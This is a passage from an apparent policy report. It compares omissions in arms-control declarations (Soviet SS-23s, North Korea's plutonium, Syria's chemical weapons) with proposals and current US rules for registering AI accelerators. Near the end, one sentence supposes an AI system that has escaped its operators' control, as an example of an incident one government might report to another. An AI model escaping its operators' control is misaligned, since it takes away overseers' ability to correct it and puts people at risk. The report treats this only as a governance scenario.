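The Soviet Union had to destroy or convert 933 tanks, at least half of them inside the treaty's area. American lawyers pointed out that half was 466.5. The Soviet negotiators called it "absurd" to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467.

The rocket forces could keep up to 1,701 armored personnel carriers outside the treaty's limits, as internal security equipment. The naval units remained exempt from declared-site inspections, but the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections of them and promised separate data in the same detail as for its other forces. The statement also closed the loophole for the future by providing that all land-based equipment of the listed types would count "irrespective of assignment," unless a text specifically provided otherwise.

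The compromise let each side keep its interpretation of Article III. The drafters wrote about equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid saying whether the treaty limited it. Senators Joseph Biden, Claiborne Pell and Jesse Helms had wanted the Senate to approve the treaty only if the Soviet Union accepted the Western reading. The committee eventually accepted the compromise, but required the United States to treat any breach of the statement as equivalent to a breach of the treaty.

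In a separate statement that day, the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armored combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces located beyond the Urals, 14,500 items in all, by the end of 1995. It also promised not to keep the transferred weapons in sets that military units could quickly take back to Europe.

This pledge was politically binding, unlike the legally binding statement on the naval units. It amounted to about a quarter of the 57,300 items that had gone east, and the Soviet Union could meet it with older weapons already there. Other countries had no right to inspect the destruction. The Soviet Union would announce the locations and numbers in advance and leave "sufficient visible evidence," which in practice meant leaving the wreckage where satellites could see it.

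Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on July 9.

### How Russia carried out the pledge

Russia took over the pledge when the Soviet Union broke up, but destroyed little equipment in 1992 and 1993 and only slightly more in 1994. In January 1995, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress it had "serious concern" about the pace of the reductions and how to confirm them. The breakup had also created a new border through the area where the equipment had been moved. IFSH (1997), a Hamburg peace research institute, traced Kazakhstan's difficulties with its own CFE obligations in 1995 to weapons that the Soviet Union had withdrawn behind the Urals.

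Six weeks before the deadline, the Russian general Dmitri Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group that Russia could not finish on time because of the cost. He asked for three more years and said the weapons were no threat because bad weather and lack of maintenance had made them useless. The group discussed his request but did not reach an agreement.

The parties settled the matter at their first review conference, in May 1996. Russia promised to complete the destruction by 2000 and provide documents to prove it. It would leave hatches and engine covers open on tanks and armored vehicles that had been ruined by the weather, and invite foreign experts to inspect the vehicles at their own expense before scrapping them. These visits gave the other parties a kind of on-site evidence that the 1991 pledge had not included.

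Russia made its new promise subject to "the availability of financial resources." The other parties accepted the promise, but under an understanding recorded in Overheid.nl's *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1997), the phrase did not affect other arms control obligations, so Russia could not use it to excuse missing a different treaty's deadline.

Russia missed the 2000 deadline for the tanks as well. On June 7, 2003, it announced that it had finished destroying them, and the United States and its NATO allies confirmed this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*.

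## Holdings left out of declarations: Soviet missiles, North Korean plutonium and Syrian chemicals

In the CFE dispute, Western governments suspected an omission as soon as they read the Soviet figures, because they had their own estimates. A government that leaves out something nobody else has counted can go undetected for much longer. The Soviet Union's INF data omitted 72 missiles in Eastern Europe, which were discovered only in 1990. North Korea gave inspectors an incomplete list of its nuclear material in 1992, and Syria gave them an incomplete list of its chemical weapons in 2013. Inspectors found signs of both omissions within about a year, but North Korea never let them measure what was missing, and they are still looking for what Syria left out.

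### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The truck-launched Soviet SS-23 was one of the missile types that the INF Treaty abolished. The Soviet Union listed its own SS-23s in the treaty's memorandum and destroyed them. In March 1990, four months after the Berlin Wall opened, East Germany disclosed that its army also had some, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997), the Soviet Union had transferred 24 to each country two years before it signed the treaty. Those 72 missiles equal about 4 percent of the number it declared in June 1988.

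Moscow said it no longer controlled these missiles and so had no legal duty to destroy them or report what had become of them. The treaty gave this argument some support. The Los Angeles Times (1990) pointed out that the agreement technically covered only American and Soviet weapons, so there might be no violation if the missiles had changed hands before it took effect. The memorandum listed what each side possessed, and by that standard the Soviet declaration may have been complete.

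American officials considered the explanation probably accurate but unsatisfactory, according to another Los Angeles Times (1990) report two weeks later. They accused the Soviet Union of "bad faith" in the negotiations, not of breaking the treaty. In 1987 Soviet negotiators had insisted on eliminating the Pershing 1 missiles that the United States had sold to West Germany, which was not a party to the treaty either. They did not mention the missiles that the Soviet Union had given to three of its own allies.

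The complaint was fair, but the memorandum's format had also made the omission easy. If it had included a line for past exports of each listed type, the Soviet Union would have had to declare the 72 missiles or lie in writing.

With no right to inspect these missiles, the United States asked Moscow for further discussions and later pressed the countries that had them. One of its main goals, achieved by 1997, was to destroy the connecting sections that join a nuclear warhead to the missile. By September of that year, only Bulgaria and Slovakia, which had inherited part of the Czechoslovak stock, still had SS-23s. Both had apparently rejected an American request in July to destroy them. Slovakia destroyed its missiles in 2000 and Bulgaria in 2002, ten and twelve years after East Germany's disclosure.

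### North Korea's initial report

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and declare its nuclear material in an initial report. North Korea's agreement entered into force on April 10, 1992, and it submitted its report on May 4. Inspections began the same month. According to an IAEA report, they were meant to verify that the information was correct and to assess whether it was complete.

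North Korea's main nuclear facilities were at Yongbyon. A small reactor had operated there since 1986, and, according to an IAEA fact sheet, construction of the nearby Radiochemical Laboratory began in about 1987. The laboratory was a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used reactor fuel and chemically separate the plutonium from the uranium and radioactive waste. North Korea showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, according to a United Nations account. The government said that this was all it had ever separated, that the plutonium came from damaged fuel rods, and that the plant had run only one reprocessing "campaign," in 1990.

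The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste that supposedly came from the same reprocessing campaign. Laboratories can test whether the two belong together by comparing their isotopes, the different forms of an element's atoms. The proportions of plutonium isotopes depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Reprocessing always leaves a little plutonium in the waste, and its isotopes should be in the same proportions as those in the extracted plutonium. If they are not, the waste came from other fuel, and the plutonium extracted from that other fuel must be somewhere else.

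Analysts can also work out when a plant separated the plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241, with half of it decaying in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so any americium in purified plutonium has built up since the separation. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation is approximately

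t = 20.6 × ln(1 + R) years.

Suppose three samples taken in 1992 have R values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.16. Their ages are about one, two and three years, which suggests the plutonium was separated in 1991, 1990 and 1989. A single campaign in 1990 could not have produced all three. Analysts need several samples because a mixture of old and new plutonium gives a misleading age between the two.

The IAEA's analyses showed that North Korea had separated plutonium in several campaigns and that the declared plutonium did not match the waste. North Korea must therefore have separated more plutonium than it had reported. But the results could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms, because a drop of solution has the same proportions of isotopes whether it came from a flask or a large tank. The amount mattered because a bomb requires several kilograms. According to the United Nations account,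 a larger reactor then under construction would have produced an estimated 40 to 50 kilograms a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

To estimate the missing amount, the agency needed to find and sample the rest of the waste. It suspected two other sites were connected with waste storage. One was a building its officials had seen in September 1992, and North Korea had covered and landscaped the other. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, raised both at a meeting in Vienna on November 30 and December 1. In his account, published by the IAEA, he was relying on an earlier North Korean invitation to see any site, whether or not it was in the initial report, and was not yet asking for a special inspection. North Korea replied that taking samples during such a visit would not be "normal." It also said the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear program.

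In February 1993 Blix invoked the special inspection procedure, according to a copy of the agency's fact sheet in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. The procedure lets the IAEA request more information and access to other locations when ordinary inspections cannot settle a question. The IAEA needed this access to find out how much reprocessing North Korea had done, according to a later agency report.

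North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, then claimed a "unique" status under the treaty. In a statement kept by the United Nations (1994), it argued that the United States had accepted inspections limited to checking that no nuclear material had been diverted since February 1993. On those terms, inspectors could track the declared material from then on but could not investigate the earlier campaigns. Even within these limits, North Korea blocked some of the inspectors' work at the Radiochemical Laboratory in March 1994, and later allowed it as "a special exception."

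That spring the inspectors lost another source of evidence. North Korea was unloading the fuel rods from its small reactor, and their composition could have shown whether the operators had replaced the fuel once before and reprocessed it. To find out, the inspectors had to sample selected rods and know where each had been in the reactor. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported Blix's warning that they had not been able to take samples properly and that within days it would be too late. North Korea kept unloading the fuel, which ended the chance to sample it properly.

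In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant in exchange for fuel oil and two new power reactors. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its initial report until a significant part of the new reactors was complete, and the project never got that far. The trade was defensible because the reactors North Korea had under construction could have produced far more plutonium than it was likely to have hidden. But it left the 1992 question open. At the end of 2002, when North Korea was disabling the agency's surveillance equipment, the IAEA reported that it still could not verify that the initial declaration was complete and correct. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

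The evidence against the initial report was strong because it came from material that North Korea itself had presented, so Blix could show that the report was wrong without a foreign government's estimate. But measuring the omission required access to two places that North Korea controlled, and the special inspection procedure gave the IAEA no way to force entry.

### Syria's twenty amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The convention requires its members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It also declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements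 the convention, verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. The declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014 were also destroyed.

None of this established that the list was complete. In 2014 the OPCW assigned a Declaration Assessment Team to resolve the list's gaps and contradictions. The team compared the declaration with documents, laboratory samples and the accounts of Syrian officials, and when it found an omission, Syria often amended the declaration. Syria had made 17 amendments by September 2021, according to Al-Bab (2021), and 20 by the time Assad fell, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

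The parties to START and CFE also corrected their data, so an amendment is not suspicious in itself. Their corrections usually closed a question, but Syria's left the number of open questions almost unchanged. There were 19 unresolved issues in 2020 and 20 in September 2021. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that the organization had reported 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven, leaving 19 in May 2026.

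The number of issues is also a poor measure of what might be missing, because one issue might concern the history of a single building and another might concern a large quantity of nerve agent. In 2021, one issue concerned an underground site called al-Nasiriyah 1, which Syria had already declared as a former chemical weapons facility. The OPCW considered the 19 remaining issues serious because they involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had not verified.

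Chemical attacks provided stronger evidence of an omission. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice at the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country. Syria had therefore either kept some sarin or made more. Assad's government denied ever using chemical weapons.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in the March 2017 attacks, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights, including its vote, which they had never done to a member before. Al-Bab reported that Syria responded by cooperating even less.

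### What inspectors found after December 2024

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to help the OPCW, whose teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved in chemical weapons work. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts several times. They thought at least four of the locations might have to be declared under the convention. The proportion is probably lower among the rest, because inspectors presumably visited the most promising places first.

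Samples taken in August 2025 from decaying buried barrels at one location contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products, and samples taken from the barrels in January 2026 contained a second agent. Syria reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had gone missing from a location near Aleppo, and its army opened an investigation. The new authorities were cooperating but did not fully control what Assad's officials had left behind.

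The authorities also handed over 37 sealed boxes of documents between January and March 2026. The OPCW then had to withdraw its staff from Syria on March 17 because of the regional war. In its reports that spring, the OPCW said it had started a comprehensive reassessment that went beyond the old list of issues and included an inventory of every site, munition and piece of equipment connected with the program.

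Inspectors returned in the spring, and in May they found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations in the northern coastal area and central Syria, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said there were more than 70 bombs and rockets, as well as ingredients for sarin, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. The OPCW has confirmed the discovery of undeclared munitions and materials but not all of these details.

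In June Syria submitted three amendments to its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty munitions. The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July. In August inspectors found that the stored items matched the amended declaration and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). This was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. The bombs were empty, so destroying them did not reveal where any remaining nerve agent might be.

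Russia, an ally of Assad, told the same meeting that the OPCW had spent more than ten years politicizing the matter and artificially prolonging it. In June its delegate had also said that the new finds needed careful, impartial verification. That request was reasonable, but the finds suggest that the OPCW had good reason to keep the case open. Russia welcomed the July decision to restore Syria's rights, which came after the new government cooperated over the discovered weapons.

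Syria's foreign minister said the country had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents by October (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). The Syrian state news agency SANA reported that the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states on November 24 that a team had identified more equipment early that month that was probably for producing or using chemical weapons.

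The work is slow for reasons that have little to do with the current government's willingness. The foreign minister mentioned land mines, damaged sites, and records that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed. Israel has also bombed suspected chemical weapons sites, and strikes that destroy weapons can also destroy evidence of how many there were. Dallafior warned in October that late payments by member states, particularly the United States, might force the OPCW to cut back its deployments to Syria, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. In Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), Katoub said he did not believe Syria would ever have a completely accurate declaration.

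### What brought the omissions to light

East Germany's disclosure came 27 months after the INF Treaty was signed. Because East Germany was disclosing its own missiles, the United States immediately knew which country had them. But the disclosure depended on political upheaval in a country that was not a party to the treaty. If the Communist governments of Eastern Europe had lasted, the 72 missiles might have stayed in their depots without anyone outside knowing.

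In North Korea, inspectors had good evidence of an omission within seven months of the initial report, without help from a defector or a change of government. Plutonium is unusual because producing it leaves waste that can be analyzed to learn when and how it was made. Inspectors can't examine a missile in the same way to learn how many others the factory made. The North Korean samples showed that some plutonium was missing from the report, but not how much or where it was.

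Syria's case combined all these kinds of evidence and still took more than 12 years. Inspectors' persistence with interviews, documents and samples produced 20 amendments while Assad was in power and forced his government to admit to more than it had declared. But the officials they questioned worked for the government that was hiding the weapons, and it could decide how much to concede each time. Inspectors found the bombs and rockets only after a new government let them into the storage sites.

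The missiles might have been the easiest of the three omissions to find by other means. The Soviet Union had delivered them to foreign armies, so both sides presumably had records of each transfer. Anyone able to compare Soviet export records with the INF memorandum could have noticed the 72 missing missiles before the Berlin Wall fell.

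## Proposals and partial registers for AI chips

Exporters of AI chips already report some of their foreign sales to the US government, under rules intended to keep advanced chips away from China. Comparing export records with declared holdings could have exposed the missing SS-23s, but governments do not give each other lists of the AI chips they hold. AI governance researchers have proposed such lists.

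### Baker's chip accounts

In an appendix to his study of nuclear verification, Baker imagines a treaty that requires each state to declare to an international organization the cutting-edge AI chips on its territory and the machines that make such chips. The declaration gives their locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers, and the state must update it regularly. Baker does not say how often, and he leaves open which chips, machines and data centers the treaty should cover.

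Reporting chipmaking machines matters because a government could otherwise make new chips and leave them off the list. If other states know how many machines a factory has, they can estimate how many chips it should have produced. START's monitors at missile factory gates similarly guarded against undeclared production.

The treaty would also allow chips good enough for a data center only in factories, data centers, storage facilities and places that destroy old chips, or in transit between them for a limited time. This is similar to the INF Treaty's rule for missiles and has the same advantage, since a large stock of chips in an ordinary warehouse would be a violation regardless of the national total.

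Baker wanted to find out whether governments could verify chip accounts mainly with methods that had already worked for nuclear weapons, and he concluded that they could. He says the scheme is not a policy suggestion. The accounts are meant to catch only very large numbers of hidden or altered chips. They would be only one part of verification, because knowing where chips are does not show what software they are running.

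He advises governments to begin with a limited system that gives them the authority to close its gaps later. Nuclear safeguards at first covered only research reactors and later expanded to all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The coalition would use chip records to support the halt. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, think such systems could cause human extinction and that the halt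 might have to last for decades.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues argue for a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms keep making models of a given scale more capable.

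To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones as factories produce them, and gather them into facilities where it could monitor their use. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, meaning chips with the combined computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Some university departments and small companies can afford that, so the rule would affect many organizations that have never trained a large model.

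Some arithmetic shows what the limit of 16 would achieve. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision often used in training. If a training run gets half of that, 16 of them perform

16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that rate they would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but about two weeks to reach 10²². An unmonitored cluster could therefore hardly complete a banned run, but it could easily complete one that required the coalition's approval. Less precise arithmetic could cut both times roughly in half.

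The coalition would find existing chips through mandatory reporting, but also through supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and challenge inspections. Unlike START's inspections, this search could begin before a declaration, which makes sense if governments do not know how many chips companies in their countries own.

Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, so they could see when chips arrived or left. A list handed over every six months would therefore matter less there than it did under START.

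A technical body would coordinate verification under a council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The draft also supports each government's own efforts to monitor the other. Under Baker's proposal, states would report to an international organization. He too expects national intelligence agencies to be important, since they supplied most of the tips that led nuclear inspectors to undeclared facilities.

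The two schemes differ mainly on whether chips could stay where they are. Baker would let them stay in any declared data center. Scher and colleagues would consolidate them, which would leave inspectors with fewer sites to visit but disrupt owners far more. Consolidation would also put a country's computing power in a few places that its rivals knew about.

Baker's accounts could support many kinds of rules, including ones that let AI development continue with safety requirements, whereas Scher and colleagues need tight control of chips because they want to stop development at the frontier. They concede that this would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages.

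### What companies report now

Existing and planned reporting systems are much narrower. The table gives their position in early December 2026.

| System | Who reports to whom | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to American-owned companies in five countries | Sellers to the US Commerce Department | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Chips for large foreign clusters that serve Chinese companies | Sellers and data center operators to the Commerce Department, when they apply for a license | In force since November 19, 2026 |
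| Chip Security Act | To the Commerce Department, which would choose the method | Bill, not yet passed |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software | Foreign cloud companies to Nvidia, for US government audits | Company policy, announced November 30, 2026 |
| Malaysian data center law | Data centers to the Malaysian government | Under consideration in November 2026 |

The first two come from a single export rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive technology, now requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS wrote in the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if someone reports the sale.

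That report is due by the first business day of the following month. It covers the product, quantity, destination, date and companies involved, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data center that only receives chips does not have to file under this provision.

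These reports are closer to START's notifications than to its six-monthly updates, because they record transactions instead of holdings. Suppose an American cloud company had 10,000 accelerators in Malaysia when the rule took effect, then received 2,000 more in December and 1,000 in January. BIS could tell from the two reports that 3,000 chips had arrived, but not that the company now had 13,000. If the company later scrapped 500 old chips, the monthly reports would not show it. To keep a running total, BIS would need a declaration of everything the company held on some starting date, like the one START's parties exchanged at the outset.

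### Large clusters and Chinese customers

The rule's other reporting requirement applies to data centers anywhere in the world. Chinese companies can use chips they are not allowed to buy by renting them over the internet from data centers in other countries. BIS now requires a license to supply chips to a foreign data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

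The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch.

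This is about 47 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored clusters. On the same assumptions as before, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month, so a Chinese company could rent a cluster just below the American threshold and complete a training run that the draft agreement would ban. The American threshold has a different purpose from the proposed limit. BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power without its approval, and does not object to American companies using far more.

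BIS counts separate sites together toward the threshold if they are connected so that they work as one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A treaty that limited cluster size would need a similar rule, because two sites at different addresses can take part in the same training run.

Sellers must find out how a foreign data center checks its customers and whether Chinese companies own or control any of those customers. If the data center will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the restricted use. But much of this information stays in the companies' files, and BIS does not receive a regular list of clusters.

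License applications may provide something closer to a list early in 2027. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold need a license within 90 days of the rule's effective date, or by February 17, to continue doing so. The applications would identify a number of large clusters, but only those whose operators come forward. Operators that use their chips only to run commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, can file an online report instead of getting a license.

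The provision may not last in its present form. It is in force as an interim rule, open for public comment until January 19, 2027. BIS previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that BIS appears to be claiming broader powers through the rule. A data center company that did not want to apply for a license could challenge the rule in court on that ground.

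### Advance approval and the cap on sales to China

BIS also collects information when it decides which foreign companies to trust. Under its validated end-user program, it approves a company in advance so that sellers do not need a separate license for every shipment. The November rule abolished the data center version of this program but kept the general one. The rule also introduced a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only entities BIS has already approved. These arrangements can give BIS detailed knowledge of a few companies, but they do not provide a count of a country's chips.

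A January 2026 American rule on sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 contains the closest thing to a treaty's numerical ceiling. The license conditions, printed in the Federal Register, limited total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of the shipments to customers in the United States for use there. If those American customers received 400,000 of a given chip, China and Macau could receive up to 200,000.

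Applying such a rule requires counting shipments to both countries. But the ceiling covers sales of a single product, so it doesn't show how many accelerators China has altogether, and the United States set it without China's agreement. It may also have little practical effect now. Nvidia has said that it no longer sells licensed H200s to China, according to Maggie Eastland's Bloomberg article *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

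### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require better records of American chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to ensure that exported advanced AI chips have a mechanism for detecting diversion. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. The measure has not yet become law, but it has a good chance because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

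Under the March 2026 committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the mechanism could be a periodic audit or inventory at the place where the chips are supposed to be. An inventory would be the closest equivalent to an arms control declaration in these American measures. But the Commerce Department could instead choose company attestations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill could therefore take full effect without anyone compiling a list of chips by type and site.

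The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. In the March text, the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable," using techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. Companies would not have to use technology that does not exist yet, but they could argue that a demanding method is not ready.

Companies have already made that argument. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

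Nvidia's later conduct partly supports him. On November 30, it announced that foreign "neoclouds," companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. If enough customers adopt it, Nvidia could know better than any government where its chips are. But its records would leave out Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors, and Nvidia could change the policy without asking a treaty partner.

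Malaysia might create a national register. Its trade minister said in November that the country's data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The plan seems to have been less definite, as 박 (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that Malaysia was considering a law to oversee data centers and the use of high-performance chips. Such a law could give the Malaysian government figures on chips already in the country, which BIS's monthly reports do not include, but it would not oblige Malaysia to share them with China or the United States.

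### Disclosure in one direction

Under all the American measures, the US government receives information but provides none in return. The measures also concern chips that leave the country. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Chip Security Act, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged," but did not propose tagging chips that stay.

Suppose an American company has 100,000 accelerators in Virginia and adds 20,000 in Malaysia. A Chinese company has 50,000 Ascend processors in China and rents 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian data center. Under the November rule, the US government receives reports of the 20,000 new chips in Malaysia. It also learns about the 1,000 rented H100s if the data center applies for a license, which it should do because the H100s are above the threshold. The Chinese government receives neither report. The other 150,000 accelerators, about 88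 percent of the total, do not appear in these reports.

China would therefore have good reason to object if the United States offered this system as the start of an arms control arrangement. American officials would learn which Chinese companies were renting chips abroad and who owned those companies, while China would learn nothing about American data centers. The Chinese companies might not know what a foreign data center had told its suppliers about them.

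The United States can reasonably defend the rule as an export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule's purpose as keeping companies from getting around existing restrictions on American technology, and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) does not mention arms control. A country can attach conditions to what it sells, and customers who dislike those conditions can buy from someone else. The reports help BIS enforce such conditions, and they would be less useful for catching smugglers if BIS shared them with the country where it suspects the chips are going.

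This answer would not work for a treaty, in which each side accepts limits because the other does. The records of CFE and New START suggest that governments tolerate one-sided disclosure only for a while. NATO members ended it after four years, and the United States ended it at the first missed update. China has even less reason to accept it from the start.

American export records could still be useful in a reciprocal system. If China declared the Nvidia chips in its data centers, the United States could compare the declaration with its records of licensed sales. China would have no comparable records to check an American declaration, since American companies do not generally depend on Chinese accelerators. The United States would probably have to offer something else in return, such as a declaration of its own large data centers that Chinese inspectors could verify.

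### What the United States and China are discussing

The US and Chinese governments now have a forum where they could raise the subject. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at the White House on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents.

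Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10, before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, that he expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The governments had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Bessent did not list declarations of chips or data centers among the next steps.

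The incident channel is more like the missile launch notifications that the United States and Russia continued after New START's data exchange stopped. One government could warn the other that an AI system had escaped its operators' control without disclosing the number or location of its own accelerators. Such a channel is easier to agree on because governments have to disclose something only when an incident occurs.

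The dispute over export controls would also complicate a proposal to exchange chip data. BIS released its new rule days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Congress was working on further restrictions. Chinese officials might therefore suspect that a list of China's accelerators would help the United States find and cut off their suppliers. In September, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

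## What a declaration of accelerators would have to contain

If the United States and China agreed to exchange lists of their accelerators, they would first need a common format. Scher and colleagues sketch one in their draft agreement. Within 120 days, each party would submit a register of every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The register would give the chips' location, type and quantity, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. Annexes would have to supply many of the definitions.

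The data-exchange annexes to START and CFE have rules for most of the fields an accelerator form would need, but few of those rules would carry over unchanged.

| Field | Closest treaty rule | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | START's list of missile types | New models appear much more often |
| Quantity | START's rule that a first stage counts as a missile | One accelerator can have several dies |
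| Identifier | START's numbers for mobile missiles | Hundreds of thousands of numbers instead of hundreds |
| Place | CFE's coordinates and site numbers | Buildings and halls need their own entries |
| Owner, operator and user | CFE's entries for forces stationed abroad | These may be three companies in three countries |
| Status | CFE's labels, such as "decommissioned" and "export" | Retired chips should still count |
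| Dates | START's updates and notifications | Companies can fill a data center between two updates |

### What counts as one accelerator

Nvidia sells its GB200 NVL72 as a complete rack, with 72 Blackwell accelerators in 18 compute trays. Each accelerator is a package that combines memory with two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 takes up 16 racks, four of which hold only networking equipment. Its 48 servers each have eight Ascend 910C accelerators, and each 910C also has two processor dies in one package. Nvidia's older H100 has one processor die.

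| Unit | One GB200 NVL72 | One CloudMatrix 384 | Nine eight-way H100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1 | 16 | Depends on the data center |
| Servers or compute trays | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| Packages | 72 | 384 | 72 |
| Processor dies | 144 | 768 | 72 |

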